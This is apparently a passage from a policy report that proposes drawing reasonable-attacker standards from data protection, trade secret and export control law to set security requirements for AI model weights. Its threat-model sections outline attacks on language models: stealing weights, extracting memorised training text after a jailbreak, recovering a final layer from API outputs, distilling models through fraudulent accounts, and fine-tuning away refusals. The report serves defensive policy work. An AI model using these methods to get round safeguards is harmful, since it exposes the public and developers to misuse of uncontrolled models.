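# Using legal standards of a plausible attacker to set security requirements for AI model weights

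## What model weights are and why a security rule must assume an attacker

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model, even without the developer's consent. The US research organisation RAND (2024) notes that several developers have published policies that match their safety requirements, including security, to each model's capabilities. Policymakers need some way to judge whether the promised security is enough. The answer depends on what they assume about an attacker's money, time, skill and willingness to break the law. Data protection, trade secret and export control law each already contain an assumption of this kind, which lawmakers made for other purposes. Whether a rule for model weights can borrow one depends partly on the law and partly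 on what attackers can do.

### Closed weights and open release

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text by running its input through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, software runs the model on a huge number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that other components also matter, including the model's architecture, the layout of the calculations.

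The weights are nevertheless what the money spent on training produces. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost, by its 2024 estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). Reproducing the weights takes the data, computing power and know-how that went into them, while someone who has the file needs only computers to run it on and the architecture, which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND also thought the weights easier to defend than the architecture, because the file for a leading model runs to terabytes and most people who work with the model never need to read it, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture.

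A developer with closed weights keeps the file on systems it controls. Others can only send queries, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which takes requests from a customer's own software. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer supplies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still counts such a model as closed, because the customer changes its behaviour without receiving the file.

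Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Many people call the result "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who release weights withhold the training data and code. According to NTIA, release has three consequences. First, users can customise the model well beyond what the developer planned, with a fraction of the effort of training a new one. Second, they can run it on their own machines, where nobody monitors how they use it. This suits a hospital that must not send patient records to a third party. Third, the developer cannot take the weights back. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The provider of a closed model can repair a flaw for every user at once,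 but after an open release, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the developer can only publish a repaired version and hope that people adopt it.

### Five attacks, and who loses by them

An attacker may do five quite different things to a model, and they do not injure the same people.

The most obvious threat is theft of the weights file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a thief who has broken into the server running the model and reached the unencrypted weights, and must now get an enormous file out of the data centre. The developer loses exclusive use of a model it paid to train. The public loses the protection of the model's safeguards, because a thief can remove them. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that give a legitimate company reason to be careful. They compare theft to open release,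 except that the stolen model is probably more capable and nobody prepared it for release.

An attacker can sometimes extract training data without taking the weights file, by getting a model to recite text it memorised during training. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and asked for the rest. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from one model after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), although most of their attempts on other books yielded a tenth of the text or less. Such extraction harms authors and publishers and, where the training data include personal information, the people described. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that extracted personal information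 from models in use. The developer keeps its technology but may face legal problems. A German court has held that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

In parameter extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of the calculation, which expands a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the short list allows. An attacker who collects more answers than that can work out the length of the list, then use standard algebra to recover the final layer, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine. They did this to two of OpenAI's smaller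 models for under $20. They recovered only one layer, which is far from a working copy of the model. Such an attack exposes one of the developer's technical secrets but does the public little harm unless someone extends the method.

Distillation also works through queries, but the attacker uses the model's answers to train a different model with similar abilities and never obtains the original weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and it becomes an attack when done without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign in which the operators did not break encryption or get into a database. The developer of a distilled model loses its lead. A joint advisory from three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale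 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), reports that the companies it accuses cut both the time and the cost of training a leading model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that the public loses as well, because a model trained this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the model that these companies copied, but the reasoning is sound enough, since someone who wants a model's coding ability has no particular reason to copy its refusals.

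A fine-tuning attack usually begins with weights the attacker already holds. More training, on examples the attacker chooses, can undo a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests or add a dangerous ability. The public bears nearly all of the loss, since a developer that has published its weights has already given up control of them. Closed models can be attacked this way too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration that worked on Meta's open Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples and close the account, which is not possible once the weights are published, so the paper goes too far in concluding that restricting open release misses the real weakness.

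One attack can also help with another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that an attacker who clones a model by querying it ("model extraction") can study the clone offline, fine-tune it for harm or use it to prepare further attacks. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one author's books brought out memorised passages by unrelated authors, so a service sold for customising a model became a way to extract its training data. A standard that considers each attack separately will understate what a patient attacker can do.

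### Why "secure" needs an attacker

Whether something is secure usually depends on who is trying to get in. System Overlord's *security is not an absolute* (2018), a post on a security blog, starts with the exceptions, such as an encrypted drive with its password on a sticky note, which is insecure against anybody. If the password is instead a random four-digit code sent by post, the drive's security depends on the attacker. The code will stop a nosy colleague, but not someone who can open the mail or try all ten thousand combinations.

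Whether an AI company is secure also depends on which attacker one expects. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. The reviews found that both could keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.

Legislators have faced this problem with ordinary locks. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security requirements generally* requires companies that handle controlled drugs to provide "effective controls and procedures" against theft. A warehouse manager could not choose a safe from that phrase alone. The next section, *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, specifies how long a safe must resist a burglar. In its 2002 edition, a safe for small quantities of the most tightly controlled drugs must withstand 10 man-minutes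 of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. A man-minute is one person working for one minute, so two burglars use up 10 man-minutes in five minutes. Manufacturers can test their safes against these figures, and inspectors can reject safes that fall short.

Engineers who certify electronic devices have taken the method further. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published as a draft by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers tamper-resistant equipment such as the modules that guard encryption keys. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to sample devices, equipment and window of opportunity it requires. The higher the score of the easiest successful attack, the better the device. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for inventing it and once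 for repeating it from a written script, and add the two scores. A layman scores zero for expertise, while a team of experts from several fields scores five for inventing the attack and six for repeating it.

Under a provision that matters a good deal for AI, the time and expertise spent inventing a new type of attack count towards the score only until a point set by the certification body. After that, the attack is treated as common knowledge and the work of inventing it no longer counts. A device's score can therefore fall, along with its actual security, even if the device itself hasn't changed.

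### Seven questions for any standard

ENISA's factors suit a physical device that an evaluator can test in a lab. The list needs some changes for model weights, mainly because an attacker may be an organisation, may commit crimes, and may return in three years. The answers to seven questions describe the attacker well enough to compare standards.

1. How much money may the attacker spend? A budget of $20 and a budget of a billion dollars call for different defences, and a standard that names no figure leaves the developer to pick one.
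2. How much time does the attacker have? Here the unit needs care. ENISA counts the hours of an unattended machine at a third of their length, on the ground that a computer works around the clock and a person works eight hours a day. Software that can run a hundred attempts side by side strains any measure based on human labour.
3. What skill does the attacker have? As ENISA remarks, the answer can change when an expert publishes a tool that novices can use.
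4. What access does the attacker start with? Carlini and colleagues assumed an ordinary customer of an API. The thief in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* is already inside the server. Between them stand the customer with fine-tuning rights and the employee with a password, and after an open release everyone starts with the whole file.
5. May the attacker hire help? An amateur who can pay specialists is no longer an amateur in any sense that protects the developer.
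6. Does the attacker obey the law? The distillers whom Anthropic accuses worked through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A standard that pictures only lawful methods would leave them out, along with every burglar and every bribed employee.
7. How far ahead must one look? A developer with closed weights can improve its defences next year. A developer who publishes has to reckon with every attack that anyone will invent for as long as the model remains worth attacking.

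The answers depend on one another, since money buys both time and skill. A standard may also leave some of the questions unanswered, and a developer and a regulator will often disagree about those.

### Taking the answers from existing law

The developer's own security team is the obvious candidate to answer the seven questions. RAND accepts that companies should build their own threat models, because much of the relevant information is confidential. But it also recognizes that when a theft would harm people outside the company, one team's idiosyncratic view of the danger affects people who had no say in it. The company also has a reason to assume a weak attacker, because it pays for all of the security but bears only part of the loss.

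This report examines the alternative of taking the answers from existing law. Whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a piece of data depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Trade secret law requires an owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. US export controls depend on who will receive a technology, and generally stop applying once the technology has been published. Each explicitly or implicitly contains a reasonable-attacker standard, which is a legal test that determines which attackers, with which resources, one must take into account.

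Neither AI companies nor their critics chose these legal standards with model weights in mind, so neither side can accuse the other of rigging them. Courts and regulators have already applied them to difficult cases, which gives lawyers precedents to argue from. A word like "reasonable" can also keep pace as attacks become cheaper, whereas a figure such as ten man-minutes stays the same until somebody amends it. But flexible wording can be hard to apply. The phrase "effective controls" was also flexible, and it became useful to people buying safes only when a table specified times in minutes.

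A more serious difficulty is that the three bodies of law use their attacker for different purposes. In data protection, the attacker helps decide whether the law applies. Assuming a more resourceful attacker makes more data count as personal, which protects more people. In trade secret law, the attacker helps decide whether an owner deserves protection, so if a court assumes a more resourceful spy, the owner must have taken more precautions and fewer owners can win. A judge may thus have a good reason to assume a spy of modest means, since this is fairer to the owner, but that reason has no bearing on who will try to steal the weights of a leading AI model.

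Under export control, whether a transfer needs a licence depends mostly on who the recipient is. A US government directive of June 2026 similarly restricted access by recipient. It barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both offline, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. A rule of this type specifies who may have a model, but doesn't address how hard others might try to get it or what would stop them.

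## Data protection law: means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, so it does not cover anonymous information. The word "identifiable" implies a possible attacker, because a record with no name on it may still lead to a person if somebody makes enough effort. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, describes how much effort to assume. One must consider all the means that the controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology now available and technological developments.

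This wording covers money, time and the future but gives no figure for any of them. It also leaves open whether the attacker may hire help or break the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has answered some of these questions, and the EU's data protection authorities have proposed answers to most of the rest.

### How the court built the test

*Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (CJEU, 2016) concerned websites run by German federal institutions, which logged each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Breyer's address was "dynamic", meaning it changed with every new connection, so only his internet provider could match it to his name. German scholars disagreed about whether such an address was personal data. On the "objective" view it was if anyone could identify him, while on the "relative" view it was personal data only for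 those who could do so without disproportionate effort.

The court asked what identifying information the website operator could realistically obtain, and did not require one person to hold all of it. It held that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much time, cost and manpower that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law did not let the provider give Breyer's name directly to the operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. That legal channel was enough to make the address personal data for the government, which ran the website, provided the German court confirmed that the channel existed.

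The court was applying the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the wording was nearly the same. The government did not need any particular wish to identify Breyer, because having a lawful way to do so was enough. Read literally, the judgment leaves out almost everyone a security team worries about, such as a criminal who steals the provider's customer list, because they would be using prohibited means.

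The attacker's skill was at issue in the CJEU's *OC v Commission* (2024). OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, announced in a press release that it had uncovered fraud by a Greek scientist. It did not name her, but it mentioned that she was young, her father worked at the same university and her grant was worth around €1.1 million. A German journalist worked out who she was. The EU's General Court first dismissed her claim because an "average reader" with no further information could not have identified her. On appeal, the CJEU considered whether the public concerned could reasonably identify her by combining the details with information on the internet. The General Court later awarded her €50,000, according to LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies indirect identifiability* (2025).

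A press release is meant for journalists, some of whom are professional investigators, so the assumed attacker must have an investigator's skills. By the same reasoning, a developer who posts weights on a site for machine-learning researchers should assume that some readers know how to attack a model.

The main issue in the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) was whose ability to identify people counts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing the name on each with a random 33-digit code. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for everybody as long as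 that link existed.

The CJEU disagreed. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as cross-checking. To guard against abuse of this approach, the court added that if a holder passes data to others who have reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for the recipients and, indirectly, for the holder too. The legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, warns against a further misreading, in which lawyers apply the reasonableness test without considering the methods that statisticians already use to limit disclosure.

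In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this holder-by-holder approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The authorities' July 2026 guidelines are based on the existing definition and the court's judgments.

### The attacker in the 2026 draft guidelines

Those guidelines, the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), contain the fullest description of an attacker in EU data protection law. The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so they are not final. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) use the consultation version and note that it may change.

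Under paragraph 22, data can be anonymous even if there is some chance of identification, so long as the likelihood is "insignificant in reality". Paragraph 26 repeats the court's reasons for ruling out a means of identification, which are that it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or is prohibited by law. The EDPB doesn't quantify "insignificant" or "disproportionate", so a company can't tell from its guidance whether to plan for an attacker with €10,000 or €10 million.

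The draft is much clearer about hired help. In Example 7, a company tests data that it hopes to share with a business partner and finds a technique that would identify the people in it. The partner could not carry out the technique itself but could easily hire someone who can. The technique therefore counts as a means the partner is reasonably likely to use, despite the partner's own lack of skill. The EDPB describes chains in which one party holds the data, another has the missing information and a third knows how to combine them. The assessor must judge how likely the whole chain is to form.

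Paragraph 29 lists the objective factors, which include the properties of the data, the restrictions on access, the additional information that would allow identification, and the cost and time of obtaining it. Assessors must also consider the technology available at the time and reasonably foreseeable developments.

Paragraph 30 then lists possible attackers, including the controller, the intended recipients, rogue employees, the person's friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, police and intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. It lists foreign intelligence agencies separately. The EDPB observes that these agencies often have money, computing power and technical experts, and may not be bound by the laws that restrain domestic ones. A footnote adds that an assessor need not consider every listed attacker in every case. A developer and a regulator could therefore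 both cite the list while disagreeing about whether a foreign state belongs in the assessment.

In paragraph 31 of the draft, the EDPB cautions developers against arguing that nobody would bother to identify anyone, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because identification can happen by accident or under compulsion. The assessor may still consider the risks the attacker would run and what the data would be worth to the attacker, to the extent that this value offsets the cost. This makes the assessment closer to an estimate of the attacker's profit and loss than a guess about motives.

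Paragraphs 32 to 34 deal with crime, and here the EDPB softens *Breyer* considerably. It starts from the assumption that people follow the law, and notes that the court's cases involved parties whom the law did effectively restrain. The assumption gives way if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that somebody will use unlawful means. Such evidence may show that:

- nobody effectively monitors or enforces the prohibition, or the penalties do not deter;
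- the gains from breaking it may exceed the cost, effort and risk;
- the data are especially vulnerable to illegal access for lack of protection;
- people have already broken or evaded the prohibition in comparable situations.

A ban in a contract carries less weight than a ban in law. The EDPB would let contractual terms complement technical measures but not replace them, since the parties may revise or ignore the terms. An AI company's terms of service are a contract, so a clause forbidding customers to extract training data would do little by itself to make extraction unlikely. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported show that some customers disregard terms of service.

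Example 8 applies the rule on crime to a media company that wants to give data to a local public authority. The company removes enough detail that nobody can identify the people in the data without privileged information, which it keeps on its servers. The servers' security is becoming outdated, but it is illegal for outsiders to break in. Because the authority is properly constrained by the rule of law, the risk of identification is insignificant and the data are anonymous for the authority.

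The company then considers who else might obtain the data. Outsiders, including some beyond the effective reach of EU law, could intercept the transfer. Hackers have already broken into the systems of this company and similar ones. Because its security is so poor, anyone who intercepted the data could probably also break into the servers and take the privileged information, so the data are not anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security and then repeat the test.

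This attacker is more realistic than the court's and can commit two crimes in a row. The example also shows that the answer depends on the holder's defences.

### How security changes the answer

The EDPB offers two ways to carry out the assessment (paragraphs 45 to 49). Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines each relevant party's access and abilities separately. This follows the legal standard most closely, but the assessor may overlook something a party can do and wrongly declare the data anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores differences between the parties and asks whether anyone could identify a person with all the available information and resources combined. The likely mistake here is to treat anonymous data as personal. An organisation may choose the simplified approach for convenience, or start with it and turn to the contextual approach if it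 finds a possible attack. But the simplified approach is a voluntary precaution, and a complainant cannot rely on it to prove that data are personal.

In the contextual approach, security controls determine which attackers count. According to paragraph 89, where data are subject to appropriate security controls, access is a means reasonably likely to be used only by authorised users, so unauthorised people do not count. This makes the test circular for a developer deciding how well to protect a file, because applying it requires already knowing what security is appropriate.

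The EDPB's Example 22 is more cautious. A research institute has a table of patients' diagnoses, protected by strong state-of-the-art cybersecurity and technical barriers to copying. The institute still assumes that the table may leak in the long run, and it considers hackers, accidental recipients and anyone they pass it on to. The table remains anonymous because an attacker could match a row to a patient only by knowing that the patient was in the study. Friends and relatives might know this, but the institute thinks it extremely unlikely that they would come across the leaked table. The institute relies on what a thief could learn from the file, so it does not have to claim that nobody will steal it. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the final version would be more useful if the EDPB explained when a well-defended organisation may disregard the possibility of theft.

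Any such judgment may change over time. Under paragraph 35, data that were anonymous become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice. It also recommends safety margins in paragraph 88, because a leak elsewhere can give an attacker the missing information. Encryption helps, but it does not guarantee anonymity. It is designed to be reversible by whoever has the key, and the assessor must also ask whether someone without the key could access the data by other means, including cryptanalysis (mathematical attacks on the cipher itself).

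According to paragraph 92 of the draft, most known identification techniques need limited resources, and many run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time. Anyone who needs more computing power can rent it. The EDPB expects AI, and especially AI agents, to lower the time and cost further. It thinks the remaining obstacle is often the additional information, which may be scattered across many places, but it notes in paragraph 93 that AI may make gathering this easier too, at least where the sources are public. If so, "disproportionate effort" will exclude fewer attackers each year without any change in the law.

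### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK kept Recital 26 when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the attacker more concretely. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* defines the "motivated intruder" as someone who wants to identify a person from supposedly anonymous information. Organisations must assume that the intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and will make enquiries or even advertise for anyone with information. The ICO also lists generative AI chatbots among the intruder's likely tools. The tribunal that hears information rights appeals also uses the motivated intruder test.

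The ICO treats the motivated intruder as a starting point. In its basic form, this attacker is much weaker than a foreign intelligence agency, and someone with only amateur investigative skills and public resources such as libraries would not steal a weights file. But depending on what the data are worth, the intruder may use specialist knowledge or equipment or "resort to criminal acts", and for financial data and confidential files an organisation should consider intruders with stronger tools and resources. The ICO's examples of intruders include stalkers, estranged partners and industrial spies, but not spy agencies. It also tells organisations to consider hacking and rogue employees.

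The two regulators also handle motive differently. The ICO wants organisations to consider why somebody might try, from financial gain to curiosity about an incident on a crime map. In one example, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics about a programme's participants. The authority supplies them for three years but refuses in the fourth because the programme has shrunk and because of two changes outside the data: a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for the participants, and the press has published more about it. The difference may not matter much for a valuable model, since one regulator scales the attacker to the value of the target and the other weighs that value against the attacker's costs.

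The ICO's guidance is itself unsettled. It has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

### Are model weights personal data?

A model trained on personal data can itself fall within the legal definition of personal data, even though a weights file has no rows for people. The EDPB reached this conclusion in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), after Ireland's data protection authority asked in 2024 whether such models always fall outside the definition. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The first is the likelihood that somebody will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the second is the likelihood that somebody will obtain such data through queries,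 whether on purpose or not. Authorities must decide case by case, using the developer's documentation.

The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data, another company that deploys it should check whether the developer processed the data lawfully.

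Scholars and regulators have disagreed for some years about whether an AI model can itself be personal data. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) argued that some models could be, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data or tell whether a particular person's record was used. Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view of language models in a 2024 discussion paper. It reasoned that a language model breaks text into tokens and keeps statistical relationships between them, so merely storing the model does not process personal data, although prompting it and using its answers may. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) replied that most language models memorise some of their training text, and that data protection law typically applies to the model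 where that text concerns identifiable people.

Hamburg describes the technology fairly, but the legal test concerns what people can get out of the data, so how the data are stored should make little difference. An encrypted address book also contains no legible names. Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost an entire novel from a commercial model, which shows that scattered numerical relationships can hold long passages word for word. A better argument for Hamburg's position is the effort required. If extracting one person's details takes thousands of queries and some luck, the means may not be reasonably likely to be used, and the model would then be anonymous. But this argument depends on a factual claim about effort, which can become false when someone publishes a better attack.

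A model can support a correct inference about a person without containing that person's data. The 2026 guidelines separate the two cases with a thought experiment. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data with everything about one individual removed, and *A* the process that turns data into a model. If an attacker can infer a fact about the individual just as well from *A(D′)* as from *A(D)*, the inference draws on knowledge of the population at large and does not make the model personal data. If the inference works only from *A(D)*, the model has kept something from that individual's records. The EDPB illustrates the first case with someone who learns that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green.

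Nobody will run this comparison literally on a large language model, because it would mean training the model a second time for one person. The EDPB accepts other evidence, such as tracing how the attacker drew the inference. Brännvall and colleagues treat membership inference, in which a tester guesses whether a given record was in the training data, as a practical version of the same comparison. The experiments discussed later address how far anyone can trust a test that finds nothing.

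Anonymity must hold for everyone in the data, so an attack can succeed by identifying a single person out of millions. But the attacker must have some way of knowing that the result is right. In an example from the EDPB, someone infers salaries from a dataset and gets one employee's right, but this does not count as identification because they can't tell which one. The same reasoning may apply to a language model that produces a real telephone number among many invented ones, but only if the attacker can't check the numbers, and telephone numbers are not hard to check.

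Whether a model counts as anonymous may also depend on whether its weights are closed or openly released. Someone who has the file can run any number of queries and inspect the weights directly, whereas the provider of a query service can restrict who asks, how often and what comes back. Brännvall and colleagues point out that attackers can evade query limits by using many accounts, and that some attacks work even when the service returns only a label. They also note that the draft guidelines leave unclear whether the "data" to be tested are the weights or the model's answers. Under the approach in the SRB case, both could matter, because the same model could be anonymous for customers who only send queries and personal data for anybody who holds the file. A thief would then hold personal data, and the developer would have to work out whether it must notify the authorities of a breach. Future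 attacks on published weights are a further problem for decisions about release.

All these attackers want to find out about people in the training data, which limits their use in a security rule. A developer can train a model with differential privacy, adding random noise so that no individual's data can change the result by more than a set amount. With enough noise, the model might be anonymous against any attacker, and the GDPR would then no longer apply to the model file. But the model could still write malicious software, and a thief would still want it.

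### The separate duty to keep data secure

If the weights contain personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR requires the developer to take technical and organisational measures, such as encryption and regular testing, that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". This standard differs from the identifiability test. The appropriate level depends on the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be.

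Recital 26 concerns the attacker's cost, so a cheap attack brings data within the law, whereas Article 32 concerns the defender's cost, so the law may not require an expensive safeguard. Article 32 does not specify an attacker. The EDPB wrote the list of attackers in its 2026 guidelines, which ranges from rogue employees to foreign agencies, to decide whether data are personal. A developer could try to apply that list to Article 32, but it does not follow that every company holding personal data must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

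The CJEU case *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) arose after hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency in 2019 and personal data from them appeared on the internet. More than six million people were affected. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation for her fear that somebody would misuse her data. The Bulgarian court asked the CJEU whether the break-in alone was enough to prove that the agency's security had been inadequate.

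According to ICLR's summary of the judgment, unauthorised access by a third party is not enough by itself to show that a controller's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR lets a controller escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the damage, which would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach. The rule is sensible for a tax office, which cannot be expected to defeat every hacker. Controllers must still be able to demonstrate that their measures were effective.

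Under the ruling, a developer could lose model weights to a capable thief and still have complied with Article 32. A court would ask whether the security was appropriate to the risk, which under the GDPR means the risk to the people whose data the developer holds. If a model has memorised a few thousand email addresses, fairly ordinary precautions might be appropriate to that risk. The court would give little weight to what a thief could do with the rest of the model.

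## Trade secret law: reasonable measures and improper means

Trade secret law protects information that gives its owner a commercial advantage because it is kept confidential. It therefore covers the capabilities encoded in a weights file, which matter little under the GDPR. Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no application. The owner keeps the information confidential and can sue anyone who acquires it wrongfully. A court must then decide whether the owner was careful enough and whether the defendant's methods were wrongful.

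The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The U.S. Code defines a trade secret as nearly any business, scientific or technical information, including programs and code, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Most states have a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, an older model law that requires "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances". EU Directive 2016/943 requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". The federal act omits "under the circumstances", but Sachdev (2025), who compares these provisions in *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets*, expects US courts to consider the circumstances when applying it too.

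The U.S. Code (2021) also defines "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one, and espionage, electronic or otherwise. They do not include reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made), independent derivation or "any other lawful means of acquisition". The EU directive prohibits unauthorised access and copying, along with any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

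The court therefore considers which intruders the owner should have planned for and, separately, whether the defendant's methods were improper. The defendant may be very different from those intruders, and the methods can be improper even if the owner had no defence against them. For example, a company that locks its doors and checks visitors' passes has planned for a nosy visitor, but it can still sue a burglar who comes in through the roof.

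### Spying from the air

The leading case on unexpected methods is *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970). In March 1969 DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret, unpatented process. Parts of the unfinished plant were visible from above. Two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took sixteen photographs of it from an aeroplane for a client they refused to name. DuPont said that a skilled person could deduce the process from the pictures.

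The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and betrayed no confidence. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, allowed DuPont's claim to go ahead, holding that a method can be improper even if it is otherwise legal. A competitor may discover a process through its own research or by reverse engineering the finished product, but it may not avoid that work by taking the secret without permission while the owner is taking reasonable precautions.

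The court thought a temporary roof over DuPont's site would be an enormous expense to prevent "a school boy's trick". It was willing to require ordinary fences and roofs, but not "an impenetrable fortress" or protection against methods of spying that owners could not anticipate, detect or prevent.

The spies in this case were not especially capable, since anyone with a small aeroplane and a camera could have taken the photographs. The court excused DuPont for not preventing this easy attack because the defence was expensive. The GDPR test would favour the opposite result, because somebody is reasonably likely to use a method that cheap.

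But an owner cannot rely on the ruling forever. Once a method of spying is well known, owners can anticipate it, and a court may expect them to adopt any cheap defence. An AI developer that left its weights unencrypted on a shared drive today would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

### Weighing the cost of precautions

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), which is also in the WIPO database, mainly concerned the cost of protecting secrets. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and their replacement parts. It kept drawings specifying each part's materials, dimensions and methods of manufacture in a vault that only authorised employees could enter. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign the drawings out. But they could make copies, and so could the outside machine shops that manufactured some of the parts. Rockwell did not insist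 that the shops return their copies, and it let unsuccessful bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies circulated outside the vault.

Rockwell fired an employee after a security guard caught him removing drawings. He then joined DEV, a competitor whose president had also worked for Rockwell. When Rockwell sued, DEV turned out to have 100 of Rockwell's drawings. DEV said it had obtained them lawfully from customers or machine shops, but could not show which customers or shops. The trial judge ruled for DEV without a trial, reasoning that Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets.

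Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, reversed that decision. He explained that precautions matter partly as evidence. A competitor who has a closely guarded secret probably did not get it honestly, and an owner who spends almost nothing on secrecy probably does not value the information much. Precautions also affect what the owner deserves to recover. If the secret has already become public, the owner would get a windfall by suing someone who happened to take it from the owner rather than from a public source. None of these reasons depends on whether the precautions would stop a determined thief.

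Posner asked whether more security would have been worth the expense and the disruption to people's work. If Rockwell had banned copying, teams of engineers would have had to share a single drawing. He wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security," and he thought a judge could decide this question without a trial only in an extreme case.

This calculation can favour strict controls on model weights. Rockwell's engineers needed the drawings to do their work. RAND pointed out that most people who work with a leading model never need to read the weights file, so restricting access to it would slow them down much less than restricting the drawings would have slowed Rockwell's engineers. But Posner weighed only the owner's costs and benefits and the public's interest in encouraging invention. He had no reason to consider harm to third parties, because a stolen drawing of a printing-press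 part is unlikely to injure anyone.

### Copying a public database by machine

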